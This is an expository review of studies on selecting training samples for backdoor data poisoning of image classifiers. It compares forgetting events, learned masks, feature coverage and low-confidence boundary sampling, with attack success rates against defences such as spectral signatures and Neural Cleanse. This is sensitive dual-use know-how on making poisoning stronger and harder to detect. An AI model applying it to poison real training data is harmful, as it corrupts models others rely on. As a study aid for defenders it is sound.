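The RD score, which takes less compute, did as well as the forgetting score at the higher poisoning rates and better at the lowest ones, where ties between the forgetting score's whole-number counts probably matter most. Wu, Han and colleagues also varied the settings used to train the scoring network while keeping the victim's fixed. At the lowest poisoning rate in that test, the attack success rate without a defence was 91.1% to 95.3%, compared with 85.7% for random selection. On one dataset of three-dimensional shapes, the RD score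 needed nearly half as many poisoned samples as the forgetting score for a similar success rate, but on a harder one neither method worked well.

When the scoring network trained for more than 15 epochs, the samples selected by RD score produced a weaker attack than random ones. By then the network had fitted the influential samples, so their scores had dropped to the level of the rest. A sample's RD score therefore depends on when in training it is measured.

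### Learning the selection together with the network

Both of these searches see only the images that chance puts in the pool. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, score the whole dataset in every round. They represent the selection as a mask *m*, with *m*ᵢ = 1 if the attacker poisons image *i* and 0 if not. The surrogate model's weights θ and the mask pull in opposite directions:

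min over θ, max over *m*, of (1/|*D*|) Σᵢ [(1 − *m*ᵢ)·ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + *m*ᵢ·ℓ(*G*(*x*ᵢ), target)].

Training lowers the loss, while the mask is updated to select the images that raise it most. Zhu and colleagues reason that a backdoor learned from the hardest samples will also work on easier ones. The mask must select the chosen number of images, with none from the target class and the same share of every other class.

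The best mask for a given surrogate model is easy to find. Poisoning image *i* adds the loss on its triggered version and removes the loss on its clean version, so the attacker ranks the images in each class by

ℓ(*G*(*x*ᵢ), target) − ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

and takes the top of each list. If a triggered truck has a loss of 3.0 and its clean original a loss of 0.1, it scores 2.9. A second truck with losses of 3.2 and 1.5 scores only 1.7, although its triggered version is harder. The rule thus favours images that the surrogate model recognises with confidence. Selection for concealment does the opposite and takes low-confidence images near the decision boundary.

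Each round trains the surrogate model for one epoch and then ranks all the images again. Fifteen rounds therefore cost 15 epochs plus 15 scoring passes, against 600 epochs for the filtering-and-updating strategy. Zhu and colleagues selected images with an 18-layer network and attacked a 34-layer one. These are their attack success rates on CIFAR-10 without a defence:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Random | Forgetting events | Learned mask |
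|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Patch | 108 | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Patch | 432 | 89.2% | 90.1% | 91.6% |
| Blend | 27 | 8.9% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Blend | 108 | 50.7% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Blend | 432 | 89.5% | 92.1% | 97.5% |

With 27 images, the attacks failed no matter how the attacker chose them. The learned mask also barely helped the patch attack on Tiny ImageNet, where it beat random selection by less than one percentage point at the highest poisoning rate tested.

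The forgetting-event method did less well in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in Xia and colleagues' own. Xia and colleagues added poisoned copies and kept the clean images, while Zhu and colleagues replaced the clean images with the poisoned copies. Zhu and colleagues also used lower poisoning rates, at which the method's advantage may be smaller.

They also found that when the victim's network trained on samples chosen by the mask, it forgot them less often than samples chosen by the other methods, yet the attack was stronger. This fits badly with Xia and colleagues' finding that the most forgotten samples matter most. Both findings could hold if forgetting depends on the whole set. Within a random pool, the network forgets the harder samples, but a well-chosen set might teach it the trigger so firmly that it forgets few of the samples in it. Neither group ran an experiment that separates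 these effects, though the trial sets that became less forgettable as they grew fit this explanation.

### Choosing without a trial attack

To use forgetting events, RD scores or the learned mask, the attacker must first plant a backdoor in a network of their own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, argue that this ties the selection to the attacker's training settings, which the victim may not share. In their tests, the selection was usually less effective when the attacker and victim cropped, flipped or recoloured images differently, or used different networks or optimizers (the rules that update the weights), than when their settings matched exactly.

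Their alternative requires only a network trained on clean images. For each image, the attacker computes the latent vector before and after adding the trigger, then the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The network represents the two images in a high-similarity pair almost identically, but they carry different labels. To tell them apart, a network must become sensitive to the small difference the trigger makes.

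Li, Sun and colleagues tested this idea with 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. As they had predicted, the 500 most similar images gave a much stronger attack than the 500 least similar ones, but both sets gave weaker attacks than 500 random images. The most similar images were concentrated in a few parts of the dataset. When the researchers instead drew 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar, the attack was stronger than with random selection from the whole set. Their final method therefore keeps ten times as many of the most similar images as it needs and draws from them at random.

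The next table gives attack success rates without a defence for a Blend trigger on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Li, Sun and colleagues ran the forgetting-event search on VGG-16, so only the victim network in the first row has the same architecture. Each rate is an average over five ways of transforming the training images. The averages exclude a sixth, which altered colours, because its printed results for the first three methods are identical for all three networks, which looks like a copying error.

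| Victim's network | Random | Forgetting events | Similarity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.6% | 88.2% | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 94.6% |

The trial attack gave the better selection when the victim used the same kind of network, and a slightly worse one when the victim used a different kind. Even then it did much better than random selection, so the selection does transfer between kinds of network. Combining the methods by searching for forgetting events only among similar images gave the best result in every row.

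In the extended version of the forgetting-event work, Li, Xia and colleagues use a related filter, which measures how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changes when the attacker adds the trigger. A small change suggests that the decision boundary is smooth between the clean image and its poisoned version, and the forgetting-event search tends to select images with small changes. Filtering by this measure before the search lets them cut it from ten rounds to one.

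### Covering the whole dataset

The 500 most similar images failed because images that score well individually can be redundant as a set. Suppose an attacker can poison two images and has three candidates. Two are nearly identical photographs of the same cat, each with a score of 0.9, and the third is a ship with a score of 0.8. Ranking by score selects the two cats. But once the network has learned to call the first triggered cat an airplane, it probably calls the second one an airplane too, so the second adds almost nothing. Choosing one cat and the ship would train the network to respond to the trigger on different kinds of image.

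Earlier methods dealt with this only indirectly. The similarity method adds randomness, and the learned mask takes the same share of each class. That balance contributes to its results. When Zhu and colleagues let the mask also pick images from the target class, the success rate was 75.3% in a patch attack with 108 images and no defence. When they also dropped the class balance, it fell to 71.5%.

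Yang, Chen and colleagues made coverage the whole criterion in their distributional feature coverage method, published in August 2026. It doesn't score images one at a time:

1. Set aside the target class. Every other image is a candidate.
2. Run each candidate through a network that someone else has already trained on general images, and scale its latent vector to length 1.
3. Group the vectors with k-means into as many clusters as there are images to poison.
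4. From each cluster, choose the image closest to the centre.

To poison 20 CIFAR-10 images, this method divides 45,000 candidates into 20 clusters, so each chosen image represents 2,250 candidates on average. The attacker can choose the images without training a model or picking a trigger first, so the same selection can be used in several attacks.

Yang, Chen and colleagues compared the method with six other selectors on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, using a patch trigger and a Blend trigger on each dataset. The attacker poisoned 20 to 150 images, or 0.04% to 1% of the training set. Of the two selectors not yet described, one ranks images by high-frequency energy, roughly the amount of fine detail, and the other estimates each image's influence on the backdoor. They measured all success rates without a defence.

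| Selector | Mean success rate, six tests | Lowest of the six | Selection time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.4% | 68.3% | under 1 s |
| Forgetting events | 87.6% | 78.7% | 3,542 s |
| High-frequency energy | 87.8% | 84.3% | 2 s |
| Similarity | 88.2% | 83.4% | 43 s |
| Influence | 89.1% | 85.4% | 2,828 s |
| Representation distance | 91.1% | 87.4% | 354 s |
| Feature coverage | 96.3% | 93.8% | 21 s |

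Feature coverage beat the next-best method in all six tests, by 2.4 to 8.7 percentage points, and average clean accuracy stayed within one point of an unpoisoned network's. The researchers also varied the victim's network in the 20-image patch attack on CIFAR-10. The success rate was at least 97% on three convolutional networks and about 90% on a transformer-based network. It was 95% to 99% for nine of the ten possible target classes. For the tenth, frogs, it was about 89%, compared with about 70% for the RD score and about 45% for random selection.

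The inventors ran these tests themselves and left out the learned mask and selection by low confidence. The absolute numbers also depend heavily on the set-up, so only comparisons within one study are informative. Random selection of 20 patched images gave 81.2% on CIFAR-10 here, while Zhu and colleagues got 0.9% on the same dataset with 27 patched images.

Yang, Chen and colleagues ran controls on the 20-image patch attack that help to explain the gain:

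| How the attacker chose 20 images | Success rate, no defence |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% |
| At random, with the same number from each class as feature coverage | 87.4% |
| One random image from each cluster | 90.9% |
| The central image of each cluster, clustering within each class | 96.9% |
| The central image of each cluster, clustering all candidates together | 98.3% |

Spreading the images over the clusters accounts for about 10 of the 17 points gained over random selection. The other 7 come from taking the central image of each cluster instead of any member, so typical images seem to be more effective than odd ones. Variety alone doesn't help if the chosen images are unlike most of the data. K-center, a method that minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen image, spreads its choices widely but includes some unusual images. Its success rate was about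 51%, well below that of random selection.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument for coverage. It compares two quantities for a small step of training: the average effect on the backdoor of poisoning any one candidate, and the average effect of the images actually chosen. The difference between them is at most

η·(*L*·√Δ + *M*·Γ).

Δ is the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest chosen image. Each chosen image stands for a group of candidates, and Γ measures how unequal those groups are in size. Training gives every chosen image the same weight, so if one of two chosen images stands for 80% of the candidates and the other for 20%, then Γ = |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6. *L* limits how fast the effect of poisoning changes between neighbouring images, *M* limits the effect of any single chosen image, and η sets the scale. K-means makes Δ small. Feature coverage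 also had the lowest average Γ of the methods tested, although it doesn't directly minimize Γ.

A small difference means that the chosen set acts like the average candidate, not that it is the strongest possible set. Random selection also matches the average candidate when averaged over many draws. The bound is therefore a better explanation for why results are steadier with feature coverage than for why they are so much higher. They may be higher partly because an attack has to work on every kind of test image, so a set that misses some kinds loses more there than it gains elsewhere.

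It is also unclear whether the best images depend on the trigger. Li, Xia and colleagues concluded that the images their search selected were effective because of how image and trigger combine, but selection by feature coverage ignores the trigger and still did better in the comparison. A method that covers the dataset and accounts for the trigger might do better than either. Later work selects whole sets of samples to poison language models. Clean-label attacks need their own selection rules because they can use only images from the target class.

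### Tests with a defence

The 2022 study of forgetting events and the RD study report success rates only for attacks with no defence in place. Li, Xia and colleagues report that samples from the forgetting-event search resist defences better than random samples, and Li, Sun and colleagues include a defence experiment for the similarity method. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested their 20-image patch attack against three detection methods (Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and MM-BD), but they base their claims for feature coverage on the results without a defence.

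Zhu and colleagues tested the learned mask against six defences that repair the network or change how it trains. With 108 patched CIFAR-10 images, the results for three of them were:

| Defence | Random selection | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 35.8% | 51.5% |
| Pruning of unusually sensitive channels | 9.6% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial unlearning | 2.2% | 7.0% |

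In this attack, the learned mask outperformed random selection under all six defences, though several of them reduced the success rate to about 10% or less. In one attack with an optimised trigger, however, the learned mask did worse than random selection after a defence that prunes rarely used parts of the network. With the mask, 30.1% of triggered images were classified as the target class, compared with 46.6% with random selection.

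None of these six defences searches the latent representations for a separate group of poisoned samples. Against a detector that does, using fewer samples may help the attacker more than choosing them carefully. In the earlier example of a label with 5,000 clean images, spectral signatures could find 100 poisoned images once they were about 5.1 units away, but 20 would have to be about 11.2 units away.

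## Choosing low-confidence samples near the decision boundary

The selection methods described so far choose samples that make a backdoor as strong as possible. Confidence-driven boundary sampling instead chooses samples that are hard to detect, by poisoning those near the decision boundary (He et al., in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, November 2024). If the target class is "dog", a blurry image of a cat that could almost pass for a dog should land among the real dogs in the latent representations once it carries a trigger and the label "dog". A typical cat image with the same trigger and label is more likely to land outside that group, where detectors such as spectral signatures would find it.

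### Where randomly chosen samples end up

He and colleagues first poisoned randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images with either a BadNets patch or a Blend overlay and trained a network on each poisoned set. They plotted the latent representations of all samples with the target label using t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. With either trigger, most poisoned samples formed a cluster separate from the clean ones.

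They also measured two distances for each chosen image:

- *d*ₒ is the distance from the image's latent vector to the average vector of its true class. They measured it without the trigger, in a network trained on clean data.
- *d*ₜ is the distance from the triggered image's latent vector to the average vector of the target class, in the backdoored network.

Most of the randomly chosen images had a small *d*ₒ, and these images tended to have a large *d*ₜ. Random selection therefore mostly picks typical members of a class, which tend to be farthest from the target class after poisoning.

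The first finding is unsurprising, since most images in a class are typical of it. The second finding doesn't follow from geometry alone, because an image can be far from the centre of its own class on the side facing away from the target class. An attacker who considered only distance from that centre might pick many such images, so the selection rule has to take the target class into account.

The attacker could measure each image's distance to the centre of the target class. He et al. argue that this takes too long on large datasets, so they use confidence scores instead. This probably saves little time, because a network already computes an image's latent vector to produce its confidence scores, and the centre is only an average of such vectors.

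### The selection rule

Let *p*_true and *p*_target be the surrogate's confidence scores for an image's true class and for the target class. The attacker selects the image if

|*p*_true − *p*_target| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small threshold. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean training set. He and colleagues usually trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, for 60 epochs.
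2. Run every training image through the surrogate, without a trigger, and record the two scores.
3. Select the images whose gap is at most ε, with ε set so that their number matches the intended poisoning rate.
4. Add the trigger to the selected images and relabel them, as in any other dirty-label attack.

On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.2 gave a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 images. The rule doesn't depend on the trigger, so attackers can combine it with many existing attacks. Selecting samples this way takes 60 epochs of training and one scoring pass, while the forgetting-event search takes 600 epochs. The paper's estimate of the overhead covers only the scoring pass, not the surrogate's training.

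The next table applies the rule to three possible outputs of a three-class surrogate. The last column is the surrogate's raw output for the true class minus its raw output for the target class, which equals ln(*p*_true/*p*_target).

| Confidence: true, target, other | Gap | Selected at ε = 0.2? | Difference in raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | No | 1.25 |
| 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | −0.04 |
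| 0.05, 0.02, 0.93 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.92 |

The surrogate classifies the first image correctly with some confidence, so the attacker leaves it alone. The rule is meant to find images like the second one. The surrogate gives the target class the higher score for that image, so it has already crossed the decision boundary.

The third image also passes, but it isn't near the boundary between its true class and the target class. The surrogate is almost certain that it belongs to the other class, which leaves so little confidence for the remaining two that their scores can't differ by much. The definition of softmax gives

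*p*_true − *p*_target = (*p*_true + *p*_target)·tanh((*z*_true − *z*_target)/2),

where *z* stands for a raw output and tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. The gap can be small because the two raw outputs are close, as in the second row, or because the first factor is small, as in the third. That factor is only 0.07 in the third row. Judged by raw outputs, the third image is about 22 times as far from equality as the second. The rule doesn't require the true class and the target class to have the two highest scores, so it lets such images through. He and colleagues don't report how many they selected.

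As printed, the rule also selects every image already in the target class, because the gap between its true class and the target class is zero. The reported poisoning rate of 0.2% is too low to include a whole class of 5,000 images, so the experiments must have excluded them.

The surrogate also scores the same images it was trained on. By the end of training, it probably gives nearly all of them a confidence close to 1 for the true class, which would explain why so few have a gap below 0.2. The network still fits those few badly after 60 passes with their original labels. Some may lie between two classes, while others may be mislabelled or unusual. A surrogate would probably give many more images a small gap if it had not been trained on them.

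The selection is fairly stable across surrogates. When He and colleagues selected 100 images for the same target class with ResNet-18 and with VGG-16, which has a different design, 67% of the images were the same. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one image on average. But both surrogates were trained on the same data, so they may have had low confidence on the same unusual images.

### The opposite preference

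Wu, Han and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. They poison the images with the highest representation distance, which is the Euclidean distance between an image's confidence scores and the ideal output for the target class. For the first image in the table, this is √(0.70² + 0.80² + 0.10²), or about 1.07. For the second, it is √(0.48² + 0.50² + 0.02²), or about 0.69. Representation distance therefore ranks the first image above the second, while the boundary rule selects the second and rejects the first. The third image has the highest distance, 1.35, so it would pass both tests.

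This compares only the formulas. In practice, Wu, Han and colleagues score images that already carry the trigger, using a network trained for a few epochs on poisoned data. The boundary rule scores clean images with a network trained much longer on clean data. A clean image with a large gap could still get a low representation distance once it carries a trigger the network has partly learned. He and colleagues compared their method with random selection and the forgetting-event search, but not with representation distance, so how much the two selections overlap is unknown.

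The researchers also disagree about how a poisoned sample near the boundary affects the network. Wu, Han and colleagues argue that it has less impact, because the network hardly has to move its boundary to fit the new label. *The Eminence in Shadow* claims instead that relabelled samples in the thin region between classes cause large changes in the weights, and that a few of them are enough for a high attack success rate.

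The loss supports Wu, Han and colleagues, at least for a single step of training. If the attacker relabels the first two images in the table as the target class, their losses are −ln 0.20 = 1.61 and −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The first image also has the larger gradient in the last layer, unless its latent vector is much shorter. But *The Eminence in Shadow* uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained network would change if one sample changed, and that estimate also depends on the rest of the data. Few clean samples lie in the region between classes, so there may be little to counteract a poisoned sample there, even if its gradient is small.

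Both claims could be true, because moving the boundary among ambiguous images is different from making the trigger work on a clear photograph of a truck, which is what an attack success rate measures. In He and colleagues' tests without a defence, boundary samples gave somewhat weaker attacks than random ones, which better fits the argument of Wu, Han and colleagues.

The boundary rule also scores each image separately, so it may select redundant images, a problem Yang, Chen and colleagues designed feature coverage to avoid. If the target class is "truck", most boundary samples would presumably be cars and few would be frogs. The network would then have little training in responding to the trigger on a frog.

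### How well confidence measures distance

The method assumes that confidence scores show how close an image is to the decision boundary. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) supports part of this assumption. It derives bounds relating the highest softmax score to the distance from the nearest boundary in latent space, and calculates them for a vision transformer image classifier. In that network, an input with a score below 60% must be less than 3 units from a boundary, compared with an average distance of 5.

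The same limits allow a wide range of distances for each score. An input with a score of 60% could be anywhere from 0.42 to 3 units from the nearest boundary. At 90%, the range is about 2.3 to 5.1 units. An input with a score of 90% can therefore be closer to a boundary than one with a score of 60%.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* also points out that the nearest class needn't be the one with the second-highest score. If the last layer is linear, the distance from a latent vector to the surface where two classes have equal raw outputs is

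|*z*_true − *z*_target| / ‖*w*_true − *w*_target‖,

where *w* is the vector of last-layer weights for a class. The denominator differs from one pair of classes to another. If it is 1 for cat and dog and 2 for airplane and dog, the same difference in raw outputs puts a cat twice as far from the dog boundary as an airplane. He and colleagues state that selection by confidence is equivalent to selection by latent representation, but this formula shows that the two can rank images differently.

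Confidence also depends on things that have little to do with an image's content. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) multiplied the pixel values of one photograph by different factors and recorded the softmax score:

| Pixel values multiplied by | Softmax score |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.879 |
| 1.0 | 0.925 |
| 1.3 | 0.969 |

In many networks, larger inputs produce larger raw outputs. If raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 double to 4, 2 and 0, the highest softmax score rises from 0.67 to 0.87, although the order of the classes stays the same. Some low-confidence images may therefore just be dark or low in contrast.

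A threshold such as 0.2 has no fixed meaning for the same reason. Suppose two classes share all the confidence and their raw outputs differ by 0.4. The gap in confidence is then 0.197, so the attacker selects the image. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets raises the gap to 0.38 without moving any decision boundary, and the attacker now rejects the image. Attackers can largely avoid this problem by setting the threshold to yield a chosen number of images. He and colleagues may have done this, which would explain why the thresholds in their paper are hard to compare. In one set of tests, a threshold of 0.2 gave 100 images. In another, where the attacker controlled training, they matched a threshold of 0.37 to a poisoning rate of 0.1. If that rate means 10%, the number of images rose fiftyfold while the threshold less than doubled, and they don't explain why.

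A better-known weakness of softmax is that a network can give very high confidence to an input unlike anything it saw in training. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) explain this in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, but they also found that confidence does moderately well at recognising unfamiliar inputs, with scores from 75% to 99% across datasets and networks. The weakness matters less here because an attacker who uses the boundary rule scores ordinary training images, which are seldom very unfamiliar.

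### Two discs and one poisoned point

He and colleagues also analysed a much simpler case mathematically. In this case, latent space is a flat plane, and each class evenly fills a disc of radius *r*. The attacker takes one point from the source disc, moves it a fixed distance to represent the trigger, and gives it the target disc's label. The victim then trains a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with the straight line that leaves the widest gap on either side.

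The analysis measures detectability by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a point to the mean of a group, adjusted for how widely the group spreads in each direction. For a point *x*, a mean μ and a covariance matrix *S*, its square is

(*x* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*x* − μ).

The covariance of a uniform disc is easy to calculate. A thin ring at distance ρ from the centre has an area proportional to ρ, so the average squared distance from the centre is

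∫₀ʳ ρ²·(2ρ/*r*²) dρ = *r*²/2.

The horizontal and vertical directions each contribute half of this, so the variance in each direction is *r*²/4. By symmetry, the two coordinates have no covariance. *S* is therefore *r*²/4 times the identity matrix, and *S*⁻¹ is 4/*r*² times the identity matrix. If the target disc is centred at zero and the poisoned point *x* lies at distance |*x*| from it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

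4|*x*|²/*r*².

The defender must estimate the mean and covariance from *n* clean samples and the poisoned one. As *n* grows, the poisoned sample's influence on these estimates disappears and the measured value approaches this formula. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the measured value differing from the formula by more than any given small amount falls exponentially with *n*.

Suppose both discs have radius 1, their centres are 3 units apart, and the trigger moves a point 0.5 units straight towards the target. The nearest point of the source disc moves from 2 units from the target's centre to 1.5, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 × 1.5², or 9. A point at the source disc's centre moves from 3 units to 2.5, which gives 4 × 2.5², or 25. The farthest point moves from 4 units to 3.5, which gives 4 × 3.5², or 49, although it is as far from the source disc's centre as the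 nearest point is.

The boundary sample is still an outlier, though much less of one than the central sample. Clean points in the target disc average 2 on this measure and never exceed 4, so a defender who removed everything above 4 would catch both poisoned points without losing a clean one. In this example, the attacker would need a stronger trigger or a smaller gap between the classes to hide even the best-placed sample.

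### The trade-off between strength and concealment

The poisoned point has an effect only if it changes the SVM's line. A hard margin exists if a straight line can put every training point on the correct side. The central point ends up 2.5 units from the target's centre and only 0.5 units from the centre of the source class, so it is still inside the source disc, surrounded by clean source points. Any straight line that puts it with the target class also puts some of those source points there, so no hard margin exists. When *n* is large, an SVM that tolerates a few errors will accept this single point as an error, and its line will stay where it would be without the attack.

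A shift of 0.5 leaves just over two-thirds of the points in the source disc inside it, so a single randomly chosen point would usually fail in the same way.

The edge point does leave its disc, and the poisoned copy lands 1.5 units from the target's centre. The SVM now places its line at 1.75, halfway between the poisoned point and the edge of the source disc at 2. At test time, the trigger moves the whole source disc 0.5 units towards the target, so it spans 1.5 to 3.5. The part between 1.5 and 1.75, which is 7.2% of the disc's area, falls on the target's side. Before the attack, the line was at 1.5 and the moved disc only touched it.

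He and colleagues give a general formula for how far the moved disc's centre gets past the line. If *m* is the centre of the source disc, *x* is the poisoned point and *a* is the trigger's shift, the distance is

|*a*|·cos φ − |*x* − *m*|/2 − *r*/2,

where φ is the angle between the shift and the direction from *m* to *x*. A negative value means that the centre stays on its own side. The attack success rate rises with this value, provided that a hard margin exists.

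In the example, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.5, or −0.75, for the edge point. Starting from a point deeper inside the source disc makes |*x* − *m*| smaller and the attack stronger:

| Distance from target centre, before and after trigger | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Triggered source points assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 → 1.5 | 9.0 | 7.2% |
| 2.2 → 1.7 | 11.6 | 11.8% |
| 2.4 → 1.9 | 14.4 | 16.8% |
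| 3.0 → 2.5 | 25.0 | 0% |

The sample that is easiest to hide gives the weakest of the three working attacks. Along this line, the success rate climbs to almost 20% as the starting point approaches 2.5 units. Beyond that, the poisoned point stays inside its own class and the attack fails. The model thus predicts that boundary samples are easier to hide and give stronger attacks than very typical ones, but that samples slightly farther in give the strongest attack.

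He et al. tried two compromises on real images. One selects only images with a gap between 0.07 and 0.25, which leaves out those closest to the boundary. The other mixes 70% boundary samples with 30% random ones. Both made the attack stronger when no defense was used but somewhat less well concealed, as the model predicts.

### What one point in a plane can't establish

This model differs most obviously from real attacks in its prediction that a single central sample has no effect. In deep networks, random selection picks mostly typical samples, yet it often produces very strong attacks. Part of the difference may be that real attackers poison many samples, but the number of dimensions may also contribute.

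He and colleagues assume that the trigger adds a feature nearly at right angles to the features the network uses for ordinary classification. A plane has no spare direction for such a feature, because the clean points already spread out in both directions. But if the two discs lie flat on a table and the trigger lifts a point above it, a flat sheet can cross the table between the discs and slope up over the source disc but under the lifted point. This puts the lifted point and the target disc on the same side of the sheet, so a hard margin exists even for a sample from the exact centre of its class. Latent representations have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such a feature.

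The extra direction also reduces the advantage of boundary samples. Suppose the trigger lifts every point by 0.5 without moving it sideways, and clean samples have a vertical variance of only 0.01. The lift adds 0.5²/0.01, or 25, to every poisoned sample's squared Mahalanobis distance, so the edge sample goes from 16 to 41 and the central one from 36 to 61. The edge sample is still the smaller outlier, but the defender can now find both by looking in the trigger's direction.

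With many poisoned samples, the limit of 4|*x*|²/*r*² no longer holds exactly, because they shift the target class's mean and widen its spread, as in the earlier variance example. If a class has 5,000 clean samples and 100 poisoned ones all at the same point, the squared distance falls from 25 to about 16.4 for central samples and from 9 to 7.5 for edge samples. Central samples still have the larger distance, but the difference shrinks from 16 to about 9.

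The finite-sample results don't show that the confidence rule finds the right samples either. He and colleagues prove that, with *n* samples per class, the selected sample lies close to the best possible one, with an error of order √(log *n*/√*n*). This expression is about 0.35 for 5,000 samples and 0.14 for 500,000, and the bound multiplies it by an unspecified constant. The proof assumes the selected sample is the one nearest the target class. It doesn't use softmax scores, so it doesn't cover errors from using a surrogate's confidence in place of distance.

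He and colleagues say that their analysis applies to any network whose last layer is fully connected. Such a layer separates classes with flat boundaries, but the earlier layers determine where each sample lies, and they also learn from the poisoned data. In their model, a poisoned sample's position depends only on where it started and how far the trigger moved it. A real network can learn to place the triggered samples in a separate cluster, even if they started near the boundary, or to spread them among the clean samples of the target class.

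## How much low-confidence selection weakened the tested defences

The two-disc model predicts that boundary samples are harder to detect than typical ones but don't give the strongest possible attack. The published tests of this prediction come from the group that proposed the selection rule. *Confidence-Driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results, and the 2024 journal version added more datasets and several checks that reviewers had requested.

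In the main tests, He and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.2% of the training set. They chose the images at random, by forgetting events, or near the decision boundary with ε = 0.2. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each poisoned set, applied a defence, and measured the attack success rate. Each figure is the average of five runs.

Four of the eight defences search latent representations: spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and SCAn. STRIP alters the input and checks how the predictions change, while anti-backdoor learning isolates the samples with the lowest training loss and makes the network unlearn them. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network, and fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active.

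| Defence | BadNets, random | BadNets, boundary | Blend, random | Blend, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.5% | 20.2% | 43.7% | 55.7% |
| SPECTRE | 0.9% | 19.6% | 9.2% | 24.2% |
| Activation clustering | 0.6% | 20.5% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| SCAn | 0.7% | 23.5% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| STRIP | 0.4% | 23.7% | 54.7% | 60.6% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 16.8% | 31.3% | 57.2% | 65.7% |
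| Neural Cleanse | 1.1% | 24.6% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 75.2% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 80.4% |

With the BadNets patch and no defence, boundary selection lowered the attack success rate by 6.3 percentage points compared with random selection. It raised the rate by 14 to 24 points under every defence except fine-pruning, which had done little against random selection either. These increases are far larger than the variation between runs. Even so, under the seven defences that worked, at most a third of the triggered images were classified as the target class.

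Boundary selection helped the Blend attack against spectral signatures, SPECTRE, STRIP and anti-backdoor learning, but made almost no difference against activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. It did worse than random selection against SCAn. SCAn had barely weakened the random version of the attack, so the attacker had little detection to avoid and was still using weaker samples.

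Without a defence, selection by forgetting events gave the strongest attacks or tied for strongest. With a defence, its BadNets results mostly fell between those of the other two selection methods, with 4.7% after spectral signatures and 13.5% after Neural Cleanse. It beat boundary selection in four of the eight defended Blend tests, but by at most about five points.

Against spectral signatures, an attacker would have gained far more by switching from the BadNets patch to Adaptive-Patch than by choosing better images for BadNets. Adaptive-Patch, which He and colleagues also tested, adds correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, to loosen the link between trigger and target class. With randomly chosen images, it still succeeded 93.1% of the time after the defence was applied, and boundary selection raised that only to 93.7%.

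Boundary selection also gave the highest clean accuracy of the three methods in all 36 combinations of attack, dataset and network that He and colleagues list. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.1% with boundary selection, 92.5% with random selection and 95.5% for an unpoisoned ResNet-18. He and colleagues suggest that relabelling an image already near the boundary moves the boundary less. But the three-point loss with random selection is surprisingly large for 100 wrong labels among 50,000.

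### Other networks and limited access to the data

He and colleagues also selected images with ResNet-18 and trained VGG-16 on the poisoned data. For BadNets, boundary selection still beat random selection under all eight defences, but by an average of 11 points, compared with about 19 when the victim also used ResNet-18. The success rate after spectral signatures rose from 1.9% to 11.8%.

The 67% overlap between the two networks' selections helps explain why the selection transfers, but about a third of the images wouldn't have been selected using VGG-16. No test with these triggers used VGG-16 both to select the images and as the victim, so it's unclear whether the gain shrank because of this mismatch or because VGG-16 responds differently to boundary samples.

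The main tests assume that the attacker can choose from the whole training set. In another experiment, the attacker could see only 10%, 5% or 1% of CIFAR-10 and poisoned a tenth of that part. This gives 500, 250 or 50 poisoned images, the same numbers that He and colleagues used in a separate test of poisoning rates with full access. The two tests together show what limited access costs. These are BadNets success rates after spectral signatures:

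| Poisoned images | Random, limited access | Boundary, limited access | Boundary, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2% | 15.7% | 24.2% |
| 250 | 0.9% | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 8.5% | 18.7% |

An attacker with access to all 50,000 images can pick the 50 nearest the boundary with the target class, but one with access to only 1% has to pick 50 from 500, few of which are likely to be near that boundary. Someone who contributes a small batch of images to a larger collection has similarly limited access, so the main results probably overstate what that attacker could achieve.

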